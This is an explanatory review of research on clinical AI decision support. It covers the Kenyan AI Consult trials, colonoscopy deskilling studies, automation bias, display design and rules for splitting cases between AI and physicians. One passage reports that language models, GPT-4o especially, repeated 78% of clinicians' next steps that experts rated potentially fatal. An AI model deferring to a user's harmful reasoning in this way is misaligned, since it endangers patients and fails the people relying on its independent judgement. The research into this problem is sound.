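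Hospitals that want to know whether sepsis alerts save lives often have only their own records from before and after the software arrived. Comparing death rates between the two periods can mislead because the alerts change which patients are diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose a hospital's physicians diagnose sepsis in 1,000 patients a year, of whom 200 die, or 20%. After the software arrives, its alerts lead them to diagnose another 250 mild cases that they would have missed before. All 250 patients recover, as they would have done anyway. The death rate falls to 16% (200 of 1,250), although the alerts have saved nobody.

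Comparing patients by how quickly their physicians responded to an alert would also be a mistake. A physician may respond faster when she has fewer patients or when the diagnosis is obvious, and either could affect survival by itself. Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning patients before any alert appears and then counting the deaths among all of them, as in the Taiwanese trial.

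### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model in ordinary consultations. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship but are not physicians. Clinicians examine the patient and type their findings into the electronic record. Whenever they finish an important field, such as the history or the diagnosis, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o.

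The AI's advice appears as a green, yellow or red signal. Green means that the model flagged no concerns. Clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow comment, but a red one interrupts them, and they must acknowledge it before they can continue. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in only about 60% of visits.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI decision support. Physicians who had not treated the patients checked the notes for errors. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The AI prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

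In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason patients did not report a clearer benefit may be that some of the apparent improvement in care was better record-keeping. The physicians judged errors from the notes alone, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, for example by showing a red alert when vital signs are missing. Several of the study's researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the model, and others worked for Penda.

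#### The randomised trial

In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The paper's authors include Penda staff but no OpenAI employees. They analysed 9,347 patients whom these clinicians saw between April and July 2025. The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

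Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The estimated absolute difference was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range: 13 fewer to one more).

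The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic treated 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman than at Pipeline for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw comparison makes the AI look worse than it is. Adjustment corrects for this, but a result that changes direction after adjustment deserves some caution.

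As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. But the researchers found no such improvement in several specific decisions they examined, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever or diagnosed high blood pressure. With AI, spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

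Clinicians also did not follow much of the AI's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel found the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

This looks like automation neglect, which may be one reason why good advice helped patients so little. However, the clinicians had seen the patients and may sometimes have known things they did not write down, such as that a patient could not afford a test or would not come back for one.

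The trial was too small to detect a modest effect on serious harm. In the group with AI, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the group without it (about 4 in every 1,000). If AI reduced this rate to 3 in 1,000, a trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues likewise estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on such rare events.

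A trial can also miss rare cases in which the AI made a large difference. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her detect a heart murmur in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One such case in several thousand visits would hardly affect the rate of treatment failure within 14 days. But an anecdote doesn't show how often the AI distracts a clinician from something equally serious.

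Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could discuss their patients, and a technical error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the AI. Penda already ran regular audits and gave its clinicians feedback, so they may have had less to gain than clinicians elsewhere. The trial also used GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed. A newer model might give better advice, but clinicians would still have to follow it for patients to benefit.

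### Whether physicians lose their own skill

All these trials measure how patients fare while the AI is available. If physicians become worse at working without it, patients may be harmed when it fails or at clinics that don't have it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of ACCEPT. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same physicians still did some colonoscopies without it.

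The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 physicians had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for almost 28 years on average.

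Budzyń and colleagues suggest that physicians who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which physicians' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. If they are right, the physicians may have become less vigilant rather than less skilled, and might recover quickly once they knew that no software would help them.

#### Objections to the Polish study

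The study was observational and used existing records, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. On 1 January 2022, shortly after the centres introduced the software, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed appointments for patients on the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier physicians may have spent less time on each examination. The study had no data on how long the examinations took.

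They did adjust for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But they could adjust only for what the records contained, and more than a third of patients' records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy. Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

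Physicians found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients whose colonoscopies used AI, which is also below the 28.4% found before the software was introduced. Either the physicians had become less attentive even when the AI was on, or the patients had fewer adenomas, and these colonoscopies don't show which.

The drop was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

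It is also uncertain whether patients were harmed. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost identical before and after (0.062 and 0.063), and physicians found six cancers before and eight after. A lower adenoma detection rate is weak evidence that losing skill causes cancer, just as a higher rate is weak evidence that AI prevents it.

If the drop is real, however, randomised trials of polyp detection in which the same physicians work with and without AI could exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, a comparison within the later period would show a gain from AI of 2.9 percentage points (25.3% against 22.4%), but 25.3% is 3.1 points lower than the physicians' rate before they had any AI. Zhou considers this claim hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the physicians in the comparison group had already used the software.

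#### The Norwegian follow-up

A prospective study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 physicians at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each physician worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The endpoint was the share of colonoscopies in which the physician found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

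| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped only the inexperienced physicians, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. After the software was gone, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before they had used it, once adjusted for differences between the patients in each period (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Without adjustment, they seemed to have kept more than half of the gain, but in the last period they saw fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom physicians found polyps less often. The researchers had expected the physicians to learn from the software but found no sign of this.

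For the experienced physicians, the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the one in Poland, where the odds ratio was 0.69, is therefore unlikely among these six physicians. But the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian one excluded polyps below 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in attention to the smallest polyps.

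The conditions also differed. The Polish physicians switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian physicians knew the software had been removed. A physician who expects to use the software again tomorrow may behave differently from one who has gone back to working without it.

The Norwegian study had no comparison group that never used AI, and every physician went through the three periods in the same order, so a general change over time could have hidden an effect. The data on inexperienced physicians were also limited, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

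At Penda, Korom and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction. The share of visits in which a clinician's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes before the AI flagged them, or learned which details it checks for in the notes. They had the software throughout, so the figures don't show how they would have done without it.

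None of these studies covers physicians who learn their work with AI from the start. The physicians in the Polish and Norwegian studies had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the software arrived, so they already had some skill at finding polyps that they could lose. A trainee who has always had polyps marked for her may never learn to find them herself, and researchers could not compare her performance before and after AI.

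## Can training or a different display help physicians use the advice better?

Physicians sometimes give the AI too much weight and sometimes too little, so a remedy that just makes them follow it less often will correct some errors and cause others. Double counting needs a different remedy. A physician who trusts the AI exactly as much as it deserves can still go wrong by counting the blood test twice, if she doesn't realize that the AI's figure already takes it into account.

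### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's

One remedy for automation bias is to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees shifts their later estimates toward it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the output and could revise.

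| | AI shown at once | Own findings first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (less disputed findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (less disputed findings) | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's advice seem to have been slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. The second case was more common, because the AI alone was 94% accurate. These radiologists rarely used the advice, changing 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the number on which they and the AI had disagreed. With so few participants, differences of a few percentage points are uncertain.

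Trials with physicians don't show a clear advantage to seeing the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary results and needs confirmation.

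In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found more agreement with the AI among physicians who had diagnosed first. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult endocrinology cases alone, then reviewed them with PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% in the first group and 45% to 62% in the second. But the correlation between the physicians' final answers and PULSE's was 0.72 to 0.88 in the first group and only 0.29 to 0.75 in the second.

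One possible explanation is that these physicians had more reason to defer to the AI. Junior specialists working alone were right in 35% of cases and PULSE in 57%, whereas the veterinary radiologists were nearly as accurate as their AI. The two groups also contained different people and were so small that individual habits could explain the result.

#### Keeping the first diagnosis from the AI

A physician who types her first diagnosis into a language model may keep her own judgement independent, but the model's answer may then be influenced by hers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI often repeated the physician's diagnoses. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, 2026) measured this effect in simulations with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight newer and older models. They gave each model the case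 alone, then the case with a clinician's reasoning, and told it to do its own analysis.

When the clinician's reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's proposed next steps that experts had rated potentially fatal.

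When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was unsure, all three recovered the accuracy they had lost. The simulations included no physicians, so they don't show how often physicians would have followed the resulting advice. As a simpler precaution, a physician can record her diagnosis where the model can't read it and show it to the model only after it has answered.

### Prompts that force reflection

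Recording a diagnosis first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick decision to make a person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested some of these. Fogliato and colleagues describe other versions that show the advice only on request or make the user wait while a deliberately slow program loads. Forcing functions reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but people took longer to decide.

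The participants were laypeople, so the result may not carry over to physicians, who have established routines and less time. The most effective interventions were also often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome, according to the review of earlier research in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing.

Forcing functions are meant to reduce automation bias, but they may make automation neglect worse. When Penda Health's clinicians had to request the AI's advice, they often didn't. If a hospital showed the advice only on request, it might prevent some errors caused by trusting the AI too much, but some patients would get no second opinion.

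A more specific prompt could address how the physician uses evidence. "What do you know that the AI was not given?" would remind her of the bedside sign, and "Which of your findings does the AI's figure already include?" would remind her of the blood test. The second question has some laboratory support, since Enke and Zimmermann's participants double counted less after a similar reminder.

### Why a first diagnosis does not reveal the overlap

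A physician can form her opinion independently of the AI even if both use the same evidence. Suppose she writes down 53% for the patient with the positive blood test before the AI shows 69%. The AI can't have influenced her estimate, but both figures include the blood test, and her written record doesn't show that overlap.

She might reason that the AI raised the odds twentyfold, from 1:9 to 20:9, and so multiply her own odds of 10:9 by 20. That gives 200:9, or 96%, the same error she would have made without writing anything down.

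The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They estimated the weights from the answers of 68 radiologists, 35 of whom had recorded their own reading just before seeing the AI's prediction. The account in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fit the pooled answers best.

A first diagnosis does let a hospital measure the overlap later. In the invented X-ray example, 25% of patients with a suspicious reading and a middling score had the disease. A hospital can calculate a figure like this only if its radiologists recorded their readings before the AI could affect them and the hospital later learned which patients had the disease.

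### Feedback and training

Feedback on accuracy is meant to correct misplaced trust. A physician who learns that the AI is right more often than she is should rely on it more. Chen and colleagues gave the eight radiologists in their prostate MRI study this kind of feedback before the second round. Each radiologist saw her accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy, and her accuracy with the AI's help. She also saw how often she had changed her diagnosis after seeing the AI's, and how many of those changes were right. She had to answer a question about the figures before she could continue.

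The feedback did not significantly improve the radiologists' diagnoses. On the 50 patients who appeared in both rounds, their accuracy with AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, compared with 70.0% for the AI alone. They agreed with the AI slightly more often in the second round, on 78.4% of patients, up from 75.5%. But in that round they also saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, so the study can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing the diagnosis earlier.

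When the radiologists overruled the AI in the second round, they were right only 35.3% of the time. On average, each overruled it for about 22 of 100 patients, and the AI was right about 14 of those 22. A radiologist who knows that the AI is better on average still doesn't know which of the 22 it got wrong.

Feedback on overall accuracy also can't correct double counting. In the rare-disease example, the AI was equally accurate whether or not its errors matched the physician's. More useful feedback would cover the physician and the AI together, such as "Of the patients you found suspicious and the AI scored in the middle, one in four had the disease." A single physician may need years to see enough such cases, so a hospital would probably have to pool the records of colleagues with similar skills.

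There is less evidence on formal training. Planted errors still misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial after their 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

### An early warning from computer-aided detection

Physicians can misread an AI's output even when there is no overlap to confuse them. The US regulator approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms in 1998, and by 2016 more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography used such software. Several studies found that it did not make radiologists more accurate. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) tested whether radiologists misunderstood the software's results.

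The 28 radiologists in the experiment estimated the probability that each imaginary patient had cancer. They saw no mammograms, only four facts for each patient: how common cancer was, how often the software flagged women with cancer, how often it flagged healthy women, and whether it had flagged this patient.

In one version, 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software flags 95% of cancers and 5% of healthy women. Out of 20,000 women, it flags 95 of the 100 with cancer and 995 of the 19,900 without it. A flagged woman therefore has a 95 in 1,090 chance of having cancer, or about 9%.

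Across all versions, the radiologists' estimates of the probability of cancer were 30 percentage points too high on average. How common cancer was did not significantly affect their answers. They overestimated the probability even when the software caught every cancer and had flagged nothing, so the true probability was zero.

The average somewhat overstates the bias. The right answer was never above about 51% and was usually below 20%, so even random guesses would have been too high on average. The task was also artificial, with false alarm rates as high as 95%, and the radiologists were volunteers with a few minutes to spare at a conference. But the study does show that a physician who sees hit rates and false alarm rates still has to do a calculation, which she may well get wrong. Software can do that calculation and show her the 9%.

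### Showing inputs and uncertainty

When the display shows a probability, the physician also needs a list of the inputs behind it, so that she doesn't count the same evidence twice. If the AI shows "69%, including today's blood test", she can see that she shouldn't adjust the probability again for that test.

Telling a physician which inputs the AI used should help most when she would otherwise have no idea, as with many risk scores. Enke and Zimmermann's participants didn't double count when they could see that a report needed no adjustment. Knowing the inputs is less useful when the shared evidence is an image. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment knew the AI's inputs and still seemed to ignore the overlap, perhaps because they couldn't tell which features had affected both readings.

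Showing the AI's uncertainty is meant to reduce misplaced trust. A physician should give less weight to a finding the AI reports with 55% confidence than to one it reports with 95%, but she can't if the screen shows only "disease present". Adding a number may not be enough, though. The veterinary radiologists saw the AI's confidence in every finding, along with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. Among those who saw the output right away, the share who reported a finding jumped when the AI's confidence reached 60%.

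| AI's confidence | Red triangle | Finding reported, AI shown at once | Finding reported, own findings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

A few points of extra confidence can't justify such a jump, so the radiologists were probably responding to the triangle. A developer could remove the triangle and leave the number, but the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment became less accurate when they saw mid-range probabilities.

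### Withholding uncertain advice

If middling scores do harm, the AI could show its output only when its confidence is high. In the invented X-ray example, a radiologist who ignored the overlap moved from 50% to 62% after seeing a middling score, when the right answer was 25%. Without the score, she would have stayed at 50%, which is still wrong but closer.

Withholding middling scores removes information that a better reasoner could have used. When an X-ray looked unremarkable, a middling score should have raised the radiologist's estimate to 38%, and without the score she has no warning. A radiologist who ignores the overlap loses little, because the score would have moved her estimate only to 9%. Withholding therefore makes sense for physicians who misuse middling scores but would harm those who use them well.

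The physician must also understand why no advice appears. If she takes a blank screen for a negative result, withholding the advice creates a new error. The display should therefore show "no confident result".

A language model has no single score to withhold, but a program can run the same question through it repeatedly and keep only the advice it gives consistently. Lopez and colleagues ran each simulation 20 times and discarded any step that appeared in half of the runs or fewer. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of suggestions rated moderately harmful that they repeated from 54.6% to 23.0%. Such a filter can't catch an error that the model makes every time, and it may discard a correct but rare diagnosis that the model suggests only occasionally.

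### Reporting only what the AI adds

The AI could also remove the overlap itself. For the patient with the positive blood test, it would report that its separate evidence doubles the odds, instead of reporting 69%. The physician would double her own odds of 10 to 9 and get 20 to 9, or 69%. If the patient's old records lacked the pattern, the AI would report that its separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4/7, because 40% of patients with the disease and 70% of those without it lack the pattern. Her estimate would fall to 39%.

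She can now correctly treat the AI's evidence as independent of her own. The last column of the table uses the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists, 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on their own.

| What the AI reports | Right answer | Her estimate, assuming independence, full weights | Her estimate, assuming independence, radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "69%" | 69% | 96% | 71% |
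| "39%" | 39% | 86% | 63% |
| "My separate evidence doubles the odds" | 69% | 69% | 57% |
| "My separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4/7" | 39% | 39% | 49% |

In the last two rows, a physician who underweights the AI moves too little, but always in the right direction from her original 53%. Across all 1,520 patients with a positive test, her average squared error is 0.249 without the AI. With the radiologists' weights under both displays, the error rises to 0.259 if the AI reports its total figure and falls to 0.239 if it reports only its separate evidence.

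This works only if the AI can identify which evidence she has already counted. The record can show that a blood test came back, but not whether she has read the result. If she hasn't, she will double her pretest odds of 1 to 9 and arrive at a probability of 18%, which leaves out the blood test. A safer message would name the test, for example "my separate evidence doubles the odds, on top of today's positive blood test".

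The AI also has to calculate its likelihood ratio among patients who already have the physician's findings, because the pattern in the records may add less information once the test is positive. A developer can check this when both findings are recorded in the same database. Checking is much harder when the physician's finding is something seen on an image or at the bedside, unless physicians have recorded such observations for many earlier patients.

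For estimates of a quantity, Amin and colleagues give a formula for the separate evidence. If H is the physician's reading, A the AI's output and λ the overlap, it is

(A − λH)/(1 − λ).

Suppose a physician estimates that a tumour measures 9 mm, the AI estimates 12 mm, and the overlap is 2/3. The AI's separate evidence then points to (12 − 6)/(1/3), or 18 mm. This evidence is weak, so although 18 mm looks absurd beside the other two figures, it should move her estimate only from 9 mm to about 9.8 mm, given the precisions from the earlier example. If she saw "18 mm" without any sign of how weak the evidence was, she might well dismiss the AI or overreact to it.

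### Training AI on what physicians miss

Amin and colleagues propose changing the AI as well as its display. Developers usually train a diagnostic AI to match the reference standard in every case, so physicians already know much of what it learns. Developers could instead collect physicians' unaided readings for many patients, compare them with the reference standard, and reward the AI for correcting the errors in those readings.

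Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Wilder and colleagues, who studied the detection of breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Wilder's team trained a model to be most effective where pathologists did badly and to learn when to defer to them.

An AI trained this way may score worse when tested alone, because it gives up some accuracy on cases that physicians find easy. Developers who sell their software on its AUROC therefore have little reason to build one. The updated mammography software described earlier improved in the opposite way, by recognising more of the cancers that radiologists had already found.

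The unaided readings also have to come from physicians like those who will use the AI. A specialist's omissions differ from a trainee's, and both may change after years of working with the software. The AI would then need new unaided readings, which are hard to get once a hospital uses it for every patient.

Amin and colleagues argue for both changes from theory and report no test in clinics. They leave measuring overlap in medical diagnosis to future research. The Kenyan clinics already use something roughly similar to the first idea, since AI Consult reads the clinician's notes and comments only where it finds a problem. But it doesn't calculate how far a comment should change the odds of disease, and the trial there compared it with no AI rather than with a display of the model's full diagnosis. A direct test would give physicians the same AI with two displays, one showing its total probability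 and the other only its separate evidence, and compare their diagnoses with the reference standard.

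## Should some cases go to the AI alone or the physician alone?

A hospital could use a delegation rule to avoid combining AI advice with physicians' judgement for most patients, rather than relying on training and better displays to help physicians combine them. The AI scores every case first, and the score determines who makes the diagnosis: the AI alone, a physician who doesn't see the score, or a physician who does. The MASAI breast screening trial used a partial version, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram and the score determined whether a second did.

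### The cost of errors and the cost of time

Agarwal and colleagues look for the rule with the lowest total cost, counting both diagnostic errors and the physician's time. For a case with AI score s, their rule picks the option τ that minimises

m × V_τ(s) + C_τ.

Here V_τ(s) is the expected error under that option, measured in missed diagnoses per case; m is the dollar cost of one missed diagnosis; and C_τ is the cost of the physician's time. A false alarm counts as half a missed diagnosis because the typical radiologist in their experiment treated it that way. They set the time cost at $10 whenever a radiologist reads the case, about what they paid per patient, and at zero when the AI decides alone.

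Consider an example with invented figures, in which a missed diagnosis costs $1,000 and the AI gives one group of patients a score of 3% and another a score of 40%. The AI alone clears everyone in the first group and sends everyone in the second for follow-up, which is the cheaper choice for each group.

| AI's score | Who decides | Missed per 100 | False alarms per 100 | Cost of errors per case | Cost of time | Total |
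|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | AI alone | 3 | 0 | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| 3% | Physician alone | 1 | 8 | $50 | $10 | $60 |
| 3% | Physician with AI | 1 | 5 | $35 | $10 | $45 |
| 40% | AI alone | 0 | 60 | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| 40% | Physician alone | 8 | 16 | $160 | $10 | $170 |
| 40% | Physician with AI | 7 | 24 | $190 | $10 | $200 |

The rule gives the first group to the AI and the second to the physician alone. In the first group, the AI's advice helps the physician, but she still costs more than the AI alone. If a missed diagnosis cost only $50, the rule would give the AI the second group too, because its errors would cost $15 per case, while the physician alone would cost $18, including her time.

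### The policy for airspace opacity

Agarwal and colleagues used the chest X-ray readings from their experiment to work out the best rule for dividing cases between the AI and radiologists when checking for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. The AI decides almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists take more cases, up to 51%. They read most of these without the AI's prediction.

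The other 49% of cases still go to the AI alone even when errors are so expensive that the radiologist's time hardly matters, because the AI's errors in those cases cost less than a radiologist's, with or without AI help. A radiologist working alone on every case spends 2.8 minutes per patient and makes errors equivalent to about 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. The rule that minimises errors reduces these errors and saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

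The best rule would be very different if radiologists combined evidence perfectly, because there would be no reason to hide the AI's score from them. Even if each missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, but only because a radiologist would reach the same decision, so her time would be wasted. Radiologists would decide the remaining 79% together with the AI.

The policy therefore includes a physician-alone option only because radiologists misuse the AI's advice, particularly when its score is middling. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the policy from the radiologists' recorded answers, so it would stand even if the radiologists made errors for some reason other than ignoring overlap. It would change if training or a better display removed the errors.

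Several assumptions matter more. The rule covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist reading a chest X-ray looks for everything. If the AI rules out airspace opacity but she still has to check the heart, the hospital saves little of her time. The rule also depends on the expert panel that served as the reference standard. The AI beat most radiologists when judged against the panel, but fewer than half when judged against the consensus of the other participants. Leaving half the cases to the AI makes sense only if the panel is closer to the truth than that consensus.

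Agarwal and colleagues did not test the rule on new patients. They report that the general pattern holds for other findings, and when they calculate the cost of reading from actual reading times instead of assuming a flat $10. But a different AI would need a different rule.

### Deciding what to disclose

Besides showing or hiding the score, a hospital could, for example, show only "likely", "uncertain" or "unlikely". Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to choose among such designs without testing each one. They measure V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after the AI reports a probability of x. (V_τ above measured errors instead.) If its scores are calibrated, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone wherever that probability exceeds V(x).

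For the remaining cases, the shape of V determines how much to disclose. If a graph of V curves upwards like a bowl, people are right more often when they see each exact score than when they see only the average score for a group. If the graph bulges upwards in places, perhaps because people stop making an effort when the AI's confidence is high, the designer should replace some of the exact scores with group averages.

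The researchers tested this in an online experiment in which laypeople judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o, without internet access. The researchers estimated V from the answers of 1,501 participants, and it was roughly bowl-shaped. People outperformed the AI when its score was between 33% and 69% and did worse outside that range. The researchers then predicted the accuracy of five designs and tested them on 2,000 new participants.

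| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No individual score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | Exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | No individual score | 67.3% | 68.9% |

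The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so dividing the cases was worthwhile. Showing people the AI's score helped them considerably when they had to decide every case, but made no significant difference on the cases left to them once the AI had decided those it was confident about. The latter finding agrees with the radiology result that each case should go to the AI alone or the physician alone.

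The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on which cases receive that probability. This assumption can fail when the person and the AI share evidence. Suppose a radiologist draws exactly the same information from an X-ray as the AI does, and the screen shows "50%". If the AI is unsure about every X-ray that gets this message, she is too, and she will be right half the time. But if the message covers a mixture of X-rays that the AI considers certainly diseased and certainly healthy, she can tell which is which and will always be right, even though the screen still shows "50%".

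Participants in the fact-checking experiment had little information in common with the AI. Among statements with the same true answer, the correlation between human and AI assessments was only 0.13 to 0.20. People who saw no score still did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. Radiologists and an image classifier that read the same X-ray probably have much more information in common, so a hospital should test the design it chooses rather than rely on the prediction.

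Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculate that if the AI's scores were exaggerated to counter automation neglect, accuracy would be 73.3% once people learned to discount them, slightly lower than with unexaggerated scores. A designer who expected people to take the exaggerated scores at face value would predict 74.7%.

The August 2026 version of the paper also estimates results for a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The best rule would still assign 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but their contribution would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. If people judged every statement with access to the model's score, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are predictions, since no participants worked with the newer model. The researchers also checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

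### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped run the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed a wider division of labour in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. As RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes it, they suggest three arrangements:

- The AI works first, for example by assembling the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
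- The radiologist works first, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- A rule allocates cases by complexity, some to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both.

A hospital could switch between arrangements, for instance by letting the AI review chest X-rays first overnight and having residents read them first during teaching. Rajpurkar argues that "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." The editorial, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI, radiologists*, claims that combining the AI's work with the radiologist's leads to automation neglect and automation bias, which separating their tasks would avoid.

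This is only partly true of the first two arrangements. A radiologist who reads an AI's summary of the history still has to decide how far to trust it, and she may never learn what it left out. Only case allocation removes the need to weigh the AI's diagnosis, and it does so just for the cases that the AI or the physician handles alone.

Others want a physician in charge of every case. Kocak and Cuocolo (2026), in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, accept that an AI may filter clear-cut cases, but insist that a radiologist provide final supervision and that experts judge every borderline scan. They cite a study of 61 readers from 17 countries in which AI assistance raised the AUROC for significant prostate cancer on MRI from 0.882 to 0.916. Assistance evidently can help, so the chest X-ray policy is not a general rule for radiology. But Kocak and Cuocolo compare assisted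 readers only with unassisted ones, and a hospital deciding which cases to delegate would also need to know how the AI performed alone.

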